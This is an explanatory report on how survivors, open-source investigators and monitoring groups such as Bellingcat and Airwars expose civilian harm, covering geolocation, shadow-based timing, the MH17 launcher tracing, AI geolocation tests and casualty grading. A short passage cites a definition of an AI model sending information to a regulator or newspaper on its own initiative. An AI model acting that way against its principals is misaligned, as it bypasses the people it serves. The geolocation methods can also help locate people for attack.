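# Open-source investigation and civilian testimony as outside alarms on military harm

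## What is an outside alarm, and what do soldiers who speak up contribute?

Armed forces kill and injure civilians, sometimes by mistake, sometimes unlawfully and sometimes as an expected result of an attack. The public learns of this harm through outside alarms or insider reports. An outside alarm is a report of military harm from people who do not belong to the force, such as survivors, reporters and monitoring groups. An insider report comes from someone in or working for the force, who may give a name or stay anonymous, and who may use official channels or go to the press. Over the past decade or so, outsiders have become much better at reporting harm, mostly through open-source investigation, which relies on material anyone can obtain, such as posted videos, commercial satellite images and public records.

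In the opening days of the war that the United States and Israel launched on Iran in February 2026, a missile struck a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Parents and neighbours could report the strike because they knew the building, the hour and many of the dead. Amnesty International USA puts the toll at 156 people, 120 of them children. In another case, a drone crew might fire on a lone car in a desert at night, killing everyone inside, including a child the crew had seen climb in, and the unit might log the dead as fighters. If no neighbour heard the explosion and no relative knew where to look, nobody outside the force would have anything to report unless somebody who saw the footage talked.

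Many cases combine outside evidence with insiders' accounts. In March 2026, ProPublica reported on the Minab deaths alongside the experience of Wes Bryant, an Air Force combat veteran who had worked on overhauling how the US military safeguards civilians. Physical evidence from the site could not have shown that the Pentagon had been moving towards implementing a plan to avoid such deaths, or that Trump administration officials sidelined it in 2025.

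### The force as an agent

Economists and political scientists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, gives a task to an agent, such as an employee, but cannot see everything the agent does. The agent knows more about the work and may want something different, so the principal needs some way of finding out what happened. *Agency Theory*, an essay on civilian control of armed forces in Africa, compares the principal to a car owner dealing with a mechanic. The owner cannot tell which repairs the car needs, and the mechanic earns more from the expensive ones.

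In *Armed Servants* (2003), the political scientist Peter Feaver treats the elected government as the principal and the armed forces as its agent. He calls obedience "working" and its opposite "shirking". A force can shirk while fighting hard, either by pursuing aims its government did not set or by doing what civilians asked while ignoring their instructions on how to do it. For example, a bombing campaign that destroys the right depots but breaks the government's limits on civilian deaths would be shirking.

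Feaver's central claim is that officers do not obey automatically, but weigh whether civilians will detect disobedience and then punish it. Earlier work on principals and agents mostly took the punishment for granted. Feaver does not, because people who hold the weapons are difficult to punish, and attempts to do it have set off coups. Suppose, for illustration, that a government has a 20 per cent chance of learning about an abuse and punishes one in twenty of those it learns about. The officer responsible then has a 1 per cent risk of being punished. If outside investigators raise the chance of detection to 80 per cent and nothing else changes, the risk rises only to 4 per cent, so better detection deters little when punishment is rare.

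Feaver's theory has a gap when it comes to civilian harm. The theory is about whether the force does what the government wants, but a government may want the harm, or not mind it. Bryant told Democracy Now!, a US news programme, that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had directed war crimes and that senior officers were carrying out whatever he told them to. If Bryant is right, the officers are working, in Feaver's sense, and an alarm addressed to the government reaches the people responsible. The alarm then needs to reach legislators, courts, allied governments, or the government's own principals, the voters.

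### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) introduced the standard terms for two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, the overseer routinely inspects the agent's work on its own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, the overseer sets up procedures for affected people to complain and waits for them to do so. The paper was about the US Congress, which seemed to neglect its duty to watch federal agencies. In Cameron and Gordon's summary of the argument (*Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, 2021), private parties will tell Congress when an agency strays, and relying on them takes far fewer resources than patrolling, so a legislature that seldom inspects has not necessarily given up oversight. An agency that expects complaints may also behave better.

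Cameron and Gordon call the person who raises the alarm a sentinel. In their scheme, the overseer must be able to check the alarm with almost no effort or expense, since the accused will otherwise call it fake. The scheme also depends on which alarms sentinels raise. Students complain about unexpectedly low grades but not unexpectedly high ones. Similarly, a survivor reports the strike that killed a brother, but a strike that left no survivors or witnesses produces no complaint. A government that relies only on such alarms hears about harm in proportion to how many people are alive, connected and willing to describe it, which may have little relation to the amount of harm done.

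Feaver applied both terms, police patrols and fire alarms, to armed forces as two of six ways in which civilians can monitor them. *Agency Theory* lists the other four as limits on what the government delegates (rules of engagement, for instance), incentives such as more autonomy for a force that behaves well, careful selection of officers, and the withdrawal of authority already given. His police patrols are audits, mandated reports and public hearings. His fire alarms are mainly the news media and defence think tanks, but also conscripts and rival branches of the armed services. Because conscripts belong to the force, a conscript's letter to a newspaper is a fire alarm but also an insider report, whereas a video posted by a survivor is both a fire alarm and an outside alarm.

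One US patrol for civilian harm is the reporting required by Section 1057 of the 2018 defence authorisation act, under which the Pentagon must give Congress and the public data on the civilians it has harmed. The latest of these reports, which The Intercept (2026) described in August 2026 using unnamed officials as sources, covered only attacks made in 2025 and so left out the whole war on Iran. One of the officials expected the number of incidents to investigate in Iran to far exceed the number in Yemen, which US forces had bombed in 2025. Airwars, a monitoring group in Britain, had already recorded reports of civilian harm in Iran on every day from the start of the war on 28 February to the first ceasefire on 8 April. The outside alarm was therefore months ahead of the official reporting, and the first hint of how many incidents the Pentagon would have to investigate came from an insider.

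Patrols also matter to fire alarms because somebody has to check what the sentinels say. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in May 2026 that cuts to civilian-harm work had left the United States unable to protect civilians adequately in conflict zones, and that the military had stopped funding a database for tracking such harm. The Intercept (2026) noted that, on the same day, the top US commander in the war on Iran said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The database could have been used to check those reports.

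Closer monitoring also has side effects. In *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, Coletta and Feaver (2006) expected that when new technology let a president see more of what commanders do, commanders who felt they were losing autonomy would tacitly bargain over how many resources the president committed to a crisis.

### Who raises outside alarms

Survivors and witnesses are the first outside alarms, since almost everyone else works from what they say or post. Bellingcat, which the British blogger Eliot Higgins founded in 2014, publishes open-source investigations and became known for tracing the missile launcher that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine that year. Airwars gathers what people publish online about civilian harm and sorts it by strike. *Civilian Harm, Accountability, and the Battle for Truth*, a blog post by an Airwars staff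 member for the Canadian policy centre CIPS, reports that the group has identified more than 15,000 incidents since October 2023 and published over a thousand of them. The New York Times and some other newspapers have visual-investigation teams that combine posted video and satellite images with interviews and documents. Human rights groups such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch interview survivors and judge attacks against the laws of war. United Nations inquiries, often commissions that the Human Rights Council appoints, collect evidence under an official mandate and also draw on the work of other outsiders, including Airwars' records.

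These groups differ in what they can find out. A newspaper can call the Pentagon and has sources there, while a monitoring group covering thousands of incidents usually cannot follow up on each one. A UN commission has legal standing, but a state can refuse it entry.

### Five tasks

An alarm needs five things before it is likely to change anything, whoever raises it. An insider can supply some of them from memory or a document, while an outsider has to reconstruct them.

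| Task | What it means | Can an insider supply it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Finding out that civilians died or suffered injury | Sometimes, if the crew or an analyst saw it |
| Locating | Establishing where and when | Yes, from strike logs |
| Attributing | Establishing which force carried out the attack | Yes, for the insider's own force |
| Explaining | Establishing what people knew, what they ordered and what went wrong | Yes, and often nobody else can |
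| Getting a response | An admission, payment, punishment or change of practice from someone with the power to give it | No, though an insider may persuade or embarrass superiors |

People inside a force are less useful for detecting harm than one might expect. A pilot sees a building from several kilometres up and does not know who was in the basement. According to the Airwars writer, the British government says it has evidence of having killed one civilian in a decade of operations against the Islamic State group. Airwars, working from public sources, has documented thousands of civilian deaths in battles that include Mosul and Raqqa, where British forces supported the American campaign. The two claims do not strictly contradict each other, because several air forces bombed those cities, and each can say that another was responsible until someone connects a particular death to a particular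 aircraft.

Attribution means connecting the harm to the force that caused it. An officer with the strike log could do this in a sentence. Outsiders have to rely on weapon fragments, flight tracks and the forces' own announcements, and they may not be able to do it at all when two allies fly the same aircraft with the same bombs.

The gap between what outsiders and insiders can establish is widest when explaining why an attack caused harm, and that explanation matters legally. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal controls for AI systems, explains that international humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilians, follow the rule of proportionality and take feasible precautions before each attack. Whether they met those duties depends heavily on what they knew and expected at the time, and an outdated map, an ignored warning and a deliberate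 order can all leave the same crater. Amnesty's investigators concluded that US forces at Minab had failed to take all feasible precautions. Outsiders can support a finding like that by showing what a careful attacker could have found out, but only the force's files and staff can show what information the planners had.

Former soldiers also have a sense of what is normal. Bryant, who helped set up the first strike cells in the campaign against the Islamic State group, said that the first few days of the Iran campaign had involved more strikes than the first six months of the earlier one. An outsider with good data might have made the same comparison, but someone who has worked in a strike cell can also explain how such a pace affects the checking of targets. That explanation is a professional judgement about a war he did not serve in, so it deserves less weight than first-hand testimony.

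Speaking up is rare partly because it is risky. A US statute, section 1034 of title 10, prohibits retaliation against service members for protected communications. The Office of Inspector General at the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, investigates alleged reprisals under the statute; its *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2026) concerned an army aviation company in Shelbyville, Indiana. Insiders may also have a grievance or misread the parts of an operation they haven't seen, so outside evidence is as useful for testing their accounts as those accounts are for filling gaps in the evidence.

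Neither kind of witness can compel a response. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* notes that President Obama asked General Stanley McChrystal to resign after a Rolling Stone article exposed a command climate that openly disparaged civilian leaders. That alarm offended the principal himself and brought a quick result. The families of people killed abroad have no comparable power over the government that sent the aircraft. They cannot vote it out, and their alarm works only if someone who can penalize that government takes it up.

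### An AI-run force

An AI-run force here means a hypothetical armed force in which AI systems do most of the planning, targeting and fighting, so that few people witness what it does. Some of today's armed forces use AI in targeting, but they still employ many people, and official policy favours keeping people in charge. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, have affirmed human responsibility and a responsible chain of human command over autonomous weapons. US policy requires such weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The same paper notes that an autonomous system may act where communications have failed, and faster than a commander can intervene. A force could therefore have a human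 chain of command and still carry out a strike that nobody in it saw.

If machines replaced soldiers, the principal-agent problem would remain, since a government would still be giving orders to something it could not fully watch. But some of Feaver's remedies would weaken. Conscripts, aircrew and analysts would no longer be there to act as fire alarms, and several of the punishments he lists, such as court martial or forced retirement at a lower rank, work only on people. The machines would leave records, perhaps fuller than any soldier's memory, but the force or its government would decide who could open them. The more of the five tasks outsiders can complete without inside help, the better they could make up for the missing soldiers.

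An AI system might conceivably raise the alarm itself, though a military buyer would probably regard that as a defect. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), a paper on the ethics of the idea, quotes a definition of this behaviour in which a model tries, on its own initiative and without a user's instruction, to send information outside its conversation, for example to a regulator or a newspaper.

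## How do investigators establish where and when a video was filmed and whose weapon it shows?

By itself, a phone video of an explosion is weak evidence of which force caused the harm. The person who posted it may have copied it from someone else or named the wrong town, and the accused force can claim that it shows a different day or country. Investigators work out the place, time and weapon from what is visible in the footage. They call finding the place geolocation and finding the time chronolocation, and most of this work requires only a browser, satellite images and patience.

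### Finding and vetting the file

Investigators first look for the earliest copy of the video, because people who repost a clip often crop it or add a misleading caption, and each upload compresses the picture further. They also look for other videos of the same event, because a second camera angle is useful later. Digital cameras often record the place and time in the file, according to GIJN, a network for investigative journalists. Most social media platforms delete this data on upload, and anyone with the right software can edit it, so investigators treat any they find as a hint.

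Users also delete posts, and platforms take down violent footage, so an investigator who finds a relevant video saves the file, the page around it, the web address and the time of saving. The investigator then computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so anyone can check years later that the file is the one the investigator saved, though not whether the video was genuine.

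These habits matter most if a case reaches court. The main standard for them is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, a manual that the UN human rights office, OHCHR, produced with the University of California, Berkeley. Fortuna (2025), in *Berkeley Protocol*, lists its six phases as online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis. Before a court will admit a file, prosecutors must typically establish its authenticity and its chain of custody, the record of who has held it and what they did with it. According to OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol*, nobody can rely on material gathered with unsound methods to establish the facts of a case. The manual also separates evidence that a crime took place from linkage evidence, which connects the crime to the people responsible. Posted videos are usually much better at showing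 the crime than at showing who was responsible.

Investigators then check that the video is not older footage. They run still frames through a reverse image search, which looks for the same picture elsewhere online. If a copy was posted before the strike, the video cannot show that strike. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, gives the example of a video of a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia that people shared as footage of Tel Aviv. Finding no earlier copy doesn't prove the video is new, because search engines miss a lot and the clip may have sat in a private chat for years. Chatbots are a poor substitute for this check. Full Fact asked several of them about fake content and false claims, and some gave wrong answers even after the charity had published its corrections.

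### Fixing the place

To geolocate a video, an investigator lists the fixed features in the frame, such as minarets, water towers, roof shapes, road junctions and ridgelines, then looks for the same combination on maps and satellite images. The language on shop signs may narrow the search to a region. DW Innovation, a team at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, has automated part of this search with SPOT, a tool that turns a typed description into a search of OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. The team's example is a search for a parking space within 200 metres of a communication tower and a power tower in the Italian town of Legnago.

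A single match between a video and a satellite image proves little, because many towns have a school beside a mosque, but a dozen features in the right arrangement, with none out of place, are very unlikely to match by chance. *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls' school* (Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, 2026) reports that Bellingcat researchers checked a video of a missile over Minab by comparing trees, buildings, walls, power poles and cables with satellite images. Mistakes tend to come from satellite images that predate new construction or destruction, and from housing estates where every block looks alike.

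Matching buildings identifies the street in view, but investigators often also need the camera's exact position and the point of impact. Suppose a minaret stands directly in front of a water tower in the video. On the satellite image, a straight line drawn from the tower through the minaret will pass through the camera's position. Another aligned pair, say a lamp post and the corner of a roof, gives a second line, and the camera stood where the two cross. From there the investigator draws a line towards the explosion. The weapon hit somewhere along that line, and a similar line from a video shot in another part of town crosses it at the point of impact. With only one video, investigators can estimate the distance from the delay between the flash and the bang. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a three-second delay puts the explosion roughly a kilometre from the camera.

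If one of these lines is off by one degree, the estimated point of impact moves by about 35 metres at a distance of two kilometres, which could be enough to put it in a barracks instead of the house next door. Wind can also carry smoke away from the crater. Investigators usually check the estimate by comparing satellite images from before and after the strike, since new damage should appear where the lines cross.

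According to its *Methodology*, Airwars counts a location as exact only if its researchers can match images of the strike to a satellite picture. A report that names a particular school does not qualify, because the weapon may have landed near the school instead of hitting it. Airwars files such a case under "Nearby Landmark" and files vaguer reports by street, neighbourhood, town or, at worst, province. Anyone mapping its data should therefore check how precise each point is.

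### Fixing the time

An upright object and its shadow form two sides of a right-angled triangle, from which an investigator can calculate the sun's elevation, its angle above the horizon:

tan(sun's elevation) = height ÷ shadow length

If a 3-metre pole casts a 4-metre shadow, the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, so the angle is about 37 degrees. Investigators need only the ratio, not the pole's real height, provided they can correct for perspective.

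The next step is to find when the sun stood at 37 degrees over that place on that date. The formula is:

sin(elevation) = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle)

The declination is the latitude at which the sun passes directly overhead that day. The hour angle is the sun's distance from its midday position, which changes by 15 degrees an hour. For example, Gaza City is at about 31.5 degrees north, and on the March equinox the declination is zero, so the first part of the sum disappears. The sine of 37 degrees is about 0.6 and the cosine of 31.5 degrees is about 0.85, so the cosine of the hour angle is about 0.7 and the hour angle is about 45 degrees. The video was therefore filmed about three hours before or after the sun's highest point.

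The shadow's direction distinguishes nine in the morning from three in the afternoon, which its length cannot do. Shadows point west in the morning and east in the afternoon. In the Gaza example, the pole's shadow would fall to the west-north-west at nine and to the east-north-east at three. An investigator who has geolocated the street can find the shadow's direction by comparing it with the line of the road. Online calculators such as SunCalc convert these solar times into clock time.

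The estimated time depends on measuring the shadow accurately. If the shadow in the example were really 3.5 or 4.5 metres long, the time would shift by about 20 minutes. Sloping ground and leaning poles cause similar errors, and the method doesn't work at night or under thick cloud. It also gives almost no information about the year, because the sun follows nearly the same path every year, so a video from the same day last year would pass the test. Even within one year, most dates have another date on which the sun follows nearly the same path. Investigators therefore need other evidence for the date. The first upload gives the latest possible date, and a satellite image that shows the building still intact gives the earliest.

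### Identifying the weapon

Sometimes a video shows the weapon in flight, and a specialist can compare its outline, wings and fins with reference photographs. More often, investigators have only remnants. Tail fins, engine parts and circuit boards may survive the explosion, sometimes with a serial number or a code that identifies the manufacturer.

Weapon remnants are hard to identify because manufacturers publish pictures of intact weapons, not burnt pieces. To help with this, Airwars and Armament Research Services, a weapons consultancy, run the Open Source Munitions Portal, an archive of verified photographs of munitions and their remains. It has one collection on US munitions used in Yemen in 2025 and another on munitions from all parties to the 2026 war in Iran. According to the portal's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran*, the New York Times used the archive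 to match a circuit board and a motor component, said to come from Minab, with pieces of Tomahawk cruise missiles photographed in Yemen.

The newspaper also warned that Iranian state media had posted the Minab photographs and that it could not confirm where the pieces had been found. Remnants are easy to move, so a fragment is much stronger evidence if a photograph shows it lying in the crater, beside features that investigators can geolocate.

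Identifying the weapon narrows down who could have fired it. Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero note that Japan, Britain, Australia and the Netherlands also have Tomahawks, but none of them was fighting in Iran, which left the United States. This reasoning fails if several parties to the fighting have the same weapon, as allies often do, or if one has captured another's stocks. Investigators then have to trace the individual weapon to its owner, unless they have flight records or an admission.

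### Tracing the launcher that shot down flight MH17

Bellingcat had to trace an individual weapon after Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 crashed in eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Russian-backed separatists were fighting Ukrainian forces in the area. In 2015 the Dutch Safety Board, which had access to the wreckage, concluded that a missile from a Buk, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft system, had destroyed the airliner. Its evidence included metal fragments shaped like bow ties, typical of one kind of Buk warhead. But Ukraine and Russia both had Buks, so identifying the type of weapon was not enough to establish who had fired it.

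The Buk launcher, a large tracked vehicle, crossed several towns on the back of a lorry in daylight, and people photographed and filmed it. Bellingcat geolocated these images and put them in order. Its *Is this the Launch Site of the Missile* (2015) gives the route as Donetsk, Zuhres, Torez and Snizhne on 17 July, then Luhansk the next morning. Shadows in one photograph from Torez indicate that it was taken at about 12:30 pm. Bellingcat's *MH17* (2015) reports that Guardian and BuzzFeed journalists visited the town a few days later and found residents who had seen the launcher pass just after noon.

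The Torez photograph shows why a shadow's direction matters as well as its length. On that date the sun over Torez reached its highest point, about 63 degrees, at almost exactly 12:30 local time. Half an hour earlier or later it would have been less than one degree lower, a difference too small to measure reliably in a snapshot, but the shadows would have pointed about 15 degrees away from their 12:30 direction.

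The launcher reached Snizhne after 1 pm, and images show it there off the lorry and moving under its own power. Before the airliner crashed, the Associated Press reported that a journalist had seen a Buk in the town, so nobody could have invented that sighting to explain the crash. A video then shows the launcher driving south out of the centre. Bellingcat concluded that the likely launch site was a burnt wheat field south of Snizhne, and the Kyiv Post quotes a later summary of the open-source evidence that puts the launch at about 4:20 pm. No posted video shows the launcher firing. Investigators inferred the launch site from the launcher's route, the burnt ground and other clues, so it is less certain than the locations of the photographs.

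Another video showed the launcher with one missile missing. The Russian defence ministry said it was filmed in territory the Ukrainian government controlled, but Bellingcat placed it in Luhansk, which the separatists held. Bellingcat's *Who's Lying?* (2015) explains that a website for Luhansk's traffic cameras included a camera pointing directly at the spot. The cameras had stopped working a week before the crash, but their preview images were still online, so anyone could compare them with the video.

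Investigators linked the launcher to Russia by matching it to a particular vehicle. Bellingcat's *Origin of the Separatists' Buk* (2014) argued that the launcher had travelled from Kursk towards the Ukrainian border that summer in a convoy of Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade. The Moscow Times' *The Devil in the Details* describes a later report that matched features on the launcher's exterior with those of a vehicle from the Kursk unit. The strength of such a match depends on how many features agree and how unusual they are, so it involves more judgement than geolocating a street. In 2018 the official Joint Investigation Team, led by the Netherlands, also concluded that the launcher belonged to the 53rd Brigade.

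Investigators also had to rule out Ukrainian launchers. A Ukrainian military video from the day before the crash showed a Buk, and many people, especially in the Russian media, thought it incriminated Ukraine. According to First Draft's *Ukraine and MH17*, Bellingcat took 19 months to place the video at a base south of Izyum, more than 150 kilometres from the crash site. Until then, investigators had no location with which to rebut the accusation. First Draft's first lesson from the episode was to avoid tunnel vision, or looking only at the details in the picture.

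On 17 November 2022, a Dutch court in The Hague found that a Buk missile launched from a field near Pervomaiskyi, south of Snizhne, had brought down Flight MH17. It convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian separatist in absentia of murder, sentenced them to life in prison and acquitted a fourth man. The judges relied on photographs and videos of the launcher, intercepted phone calls and witness statements. Outside investigators had worked out the launcher's route and probable launch site within months of the crash. The court did not establish who fired the missile or on whose order, which images of the launcher in transit could not have shown.

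### Can AI do the geolocating?

Searching for a street can take days, so investigators have tried using AI chatbots for this. In an early test in 2023, which GIJN republished, Bellingcat gave Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard a photograph along with the city and date. Both still needed a lot of prompting to produce even a halfway satisfactory answer.

Bellingcat ran a larger test in June 2025. It asked each of 20 models to locate 25 of its staff's holiday photographs and compared the results with Google Lens, a reverse image search. The photographs came from every continent and ranged from cities to remote countryside, with and without helpful features such as signs. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best, but that only a few ChatGPT models beat Google Lens, and only slightly.

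Two months later Bellingcat repeated the test with 24 models. It dropped five photographs that it had since published, because a model might have found them online, and scored each answer from 0, for no attempt, to 10, for a correct and specific place such as a neighbourhood or trail. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Google's AI Mode came first and that OpenAI's newer GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high. For a photograph of a beach hotel and a Ferris wheel at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, only AI Mode named the town, while GPT-5's more powerful versions chose a beach in France. Most models invented details at some point. OpenAI had also withdrawn o4-mini-high, the winner in June, so investigators who had come to rely on it could no longer use it.

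The models have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) reported a test of models without search tools on 6,000 geotagged social media photographs. Anthropic's best model had a median error of 37 kilometres and placed 23.7 per cent of the photographs within one kilometre. The company called this close to superhuman, citing a median error of 151 kilometres for the top players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess the location of Google Street View images. But the players were looking at different pictures, and success at naming the right region of the world is a loose guide to success at finding a particular building.

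The next month, Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested the claim for Bellingcat in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, using 52 harder photographs that had never been online. They explain that the game's scoring barely penalises the errors that matter most to investigators. Under the formula that Stanford researchers reconstructed, a guess d kilometres away earns about 5,000 × e^(−d/1,493) points. A guess 500 metres off earns 4,998 points and one 5 kilometres off earns 4,983, although only the closer guess would be much help in finding a bombed house. Postma and Ramalho added a logarithmic score, in which reducing the error from 5 kilometres to 500 metres counts as much as reducing it from 500 kilometres to 50.

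Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon performed best. The leading models placed more than half of the 52 photographs within 25 kilometres, and several models placed at least 10 within one kilometre. None came close to finding the exact spot reliably. In early trials, Bellingcat's own tools for AI agents improved the results further. For now, models seem most useful at the start of a search, when an investigator has no idea of the region. The investigator still has to match walls and power poles afterwards. Willison (2025) quotes Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat comparing the change to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one, since the cook still has to check the result.

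Investigators who use an AI model to locate a video still need to show matching features that a sceptic can inspect, because the model's answer is harder to check if it comes without an explanation. Researchers at Georgia Tech (2026) asked expert geolocators to record their reasons for each location and compared these with the models' reasons. The best model scored 90 per cent on location against the experts' 96, but its reasons were often vague or missing. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* describes a test of seven chatbots on news photographs by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. The chatbots did better on place than on date, and a wrong place often led to a wrong date.

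Armed forces can use the same models. Anthropic ran its test to measure how well AI could help locate people for surveillance or attack, and it argued that the cost of analysts' time, more than secrecy, had protected many potential targets. A survivor who films an airstrike from her window may also reveal to the force that carried it out where she lives. Under the United Nations manual, investigators should protect people's physical safety as well as their files, which can mean withholding the camera position they worked out.

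## How does Airwars record civilian deaths from public sources?

Airwars tries to record every reported case of civilian harm in the wars it follows, so it has to accept less certainty about each case than Bellingcat, which spent months tracing one missile launcher. According to Airwars' *Casualty Recording*, the group's archive covers 12 conflicts and contains 12,550 incidents, 77,340 deaths and 192,885 preserved items of evidence, or about 15 items per incident.

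### From a post to an incident record

Airwars researchers read local-language news and social media every day, looking for claims that a military action hurt civilians. The first claim may come from a residents' Facebook group, a page that commemorates the dead, a YouTube clip or a local monitoring group. Airwars also links to militant propaganda that bears directly on an event, and labels it. Airwars defines a civilian as a person who was taking no active part in the fighting.

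Each record starts from a claim with a particular date and place. A researcher uses keywords from the claim, such as a family name, to search for everything else that refers to the same event, and archives all of it under one code. The code for a strike in Yemen on 6 April 2025, for example, is USYEM250406a. Mistakes in matching sources to events distort the totals. If one post names a family and another names only the street, a researcher could record one strike as two and count the dead twice. A researcher could also record two strikes on the same street in one night as a single incident.

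Casualty recorders then write an account of the strike, list the people it killed and injured, and assess how far the sources agree on who was responsible. Geolocators locate the strike as precisely as the images allow. Every record goes through at least three rounds of review, according to Airwars' *Source Library Explanatory Note* (2026), and a public codebook defines the values that reviewers may enter.

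Researchers keep revising records after publication. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* includes a record of an incident attributed to the Israeli military, which the group first published on 21 October 2023 and last updated on 15 December 2024. The updated record lists 13 to 18 dead and names 13 of them. Researchers had matched nine of the names to identity numbers on the Gaza health ministry's lists. Readers can report errors, and relatives can ask Airwars to add or remove a photograph.

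### The grades, applied to one strike

Airwars gives each allegation a provisional grade. The table below applies its grading criteria to the strike of 6 April 2025 on a house in Sanaa, Yemen. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) identifies the house as the home of Sheikh Saleh Al-Suhaili, who may have belonged to the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that the United States was bombing. He survived with injuries. Local sources reported that at least three of his children died.

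| Grade | Criteria | When the Sanaa strike would get this grade |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A specific force has accepted that it killed or injured non-combatants or allied troops | The United States admits it |
| Fair | Two or more credible sources report the harm, often with photographs, video or victims' details, and a force probably or certainly acted nearby on that date | Several local sources report the dead children while US aircraft are bombing Sanaa |
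| Weak | Only one source reports the harm, though often with victims' details and pictures, and with confirmed strikes nearby if the attacker was a foreign force | Only one local page reports the deaths |
| Contested | Sources blame more than one force, or also blame ground fighting | Some residents blame a stray Houthi air-defence missile |
| Discounted | Researchers or others can show that the dead were fighters or that another party was probably responsible, or Airwars decides that the strike probably harmed no civilians | Evidence emerges that everyone killed was a Houthi fighter |
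| No civilian harm reported | Someone reports a strike but does not claim that it harmed civilians (mainly for US counter-terrorism strikes outside regular battlefields) | Reports mention only a damaged house |

Based on the evidence available in 2025, the strike met the criteria for "Fair". In August 2026, the Pentagon's report to Congress accepted that the strike had killed five civilians and injured 25, which meets the criterion for "Confirmed".

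Airwars uses Weak and Fair to describe how much evidence there is, but Confirmed depends on what the accused force has admitted. An attack with video, a crater and 50 named victims remains Fair for as long as the force denies it. Readers who treat only Confirmed cases as proven therefore leave out any deaths the force denies, however strong the evidence.

Airwars judges separately whether a strike took place and who carried it out, sometimes on thin evidence. For one Gaza incident of 29 October 2023, it found only one source that named the Israeli military, an account on X. Researchers also matched most of the victims' names to the health ministry's lists, which describe the people on them as victims of Israeli aggression. On that basis they marked the incident a "likely strike". The conclusion is plausible because Israel was bombing Gaza heavily at the time, but the title of a ministry list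 is not independent evidence of who fired a particular weapon.

### Minimum and maximum counts

Local sources often disagree about a death toll, especially in the first hours, so Airwars records a minimum and a maximum. To get a range for a whole war, it adds up the minimums and the maximums separately. The range shows how far the reports differ. It is not a statistical margin of error, and the true number can lie outside it. Airwars first put the Sanaa toll at three to four, but the US figure turned out to be five, which Airwars now lists. An outside count can therefore be too low even for a strike that several people have described, and it omits strikes that nobody reported.

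### What the Source Library adds

Review is slow, and researchers find incidents much faster than their colleagues can assess them, so a large backlog of unpublished incidents has built up since October 2023. Until recently, no one outside Airwars could use the evidence for those incidents.

The Source Library, which Airwars described in May 2026, lets selected users see the archived posts, pictures and provisional labels for incidents found since spring 2025 before the assessments are finished. The labels include the number of deaths each source reports. A reporter could use this material to find a witness while memories are fresh, or to look for a video that has since disappeared from the original site.

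Airwars calls incidents at this stage "researched" and finished ones "assessed". A researched incident has no reviewed death toll, no attribution to a force and only a preliminary location. Users may not share the links publicly, and Airwars withdraws access from anyone who does. These restrictions prevent people from quoting unchecked claims as the group's findings, but most of the public must wait for the assessment.

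### Gaza: two lists of names

The Gaza health ministry's death toll was intensely disputed in the autumn of 2023. The National (2024) reported that Israeli officials, including the foreign minister, Israel Katz, questioned the figures because Hamas controlled the ministry. Late that October the ministry responded to such criticism by publishing a list of 7,000 names, and Airwars saw a way to test it.

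Researchers collected the names of victims from the first 17 days of the war, using social media and local reports. They published the results as *One Name, Two Lists* in July 2024. The Irish Examiner's *Nearly 3,000 Palestinians killed in first days of Gaza war* gives a total of 2,993 named victims in almost 350 incidents. Children were the largest group, at 1,129, according to *Nearly 3,000 Palestinians killed in first days of Gaza war*, a Guardian article reposted by the Dutch campaign group Palestina Komitee.

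The researchers then found 2,236 of their names, or 74.7 per cent, on the ministry's list. If the ministry had invented its list, private mourning posts would not have matched it so often. Middle East Eye's *Airwars* quotes Mike Spagat, a specialist in casualty figures at Royal Holloway, University of London, who called the result a strong validation of both the list and the posts but added that neither list was complete.

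The 2,236 matched names made up only about a third of the ministry's 7,000, so the ministry had recorded many people whom Airwars had not. Some of them may have been fighters, whom Airwars does not set out to record, and the ministry's list also covered a few later days. The comparison is good evidence that the people on the ministry's list were real and had died, but it doesn't establish how many were civilians.

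A later study made the same kind of comparison over a longer period and also estimated the deaths that no list contained. In the figures Airwars quotes, 1,721 of 3,190 names from social media (54 per cent) appeared on the ministry's list. The study collected its posts differently, so the lower figure may not mean that the ministry's records had become worse. Common Dreams, a progressive US news site, cites Israeli media reports that the Israeli military has since accepted a toll of more than 70,000, after two years of denial.

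### Syria: one archive, several totals

Russia began bombing Syria in September 2015 in support of Bashar al-Assad's government, and continued until Assad fell in December 2024. Airwars (2025) published the last of its records of 4,941 incidents from this campaign in August 2025, after nine years of work on more than 60,000 sources. It found reports of as many as 25,256 civilian deaths.

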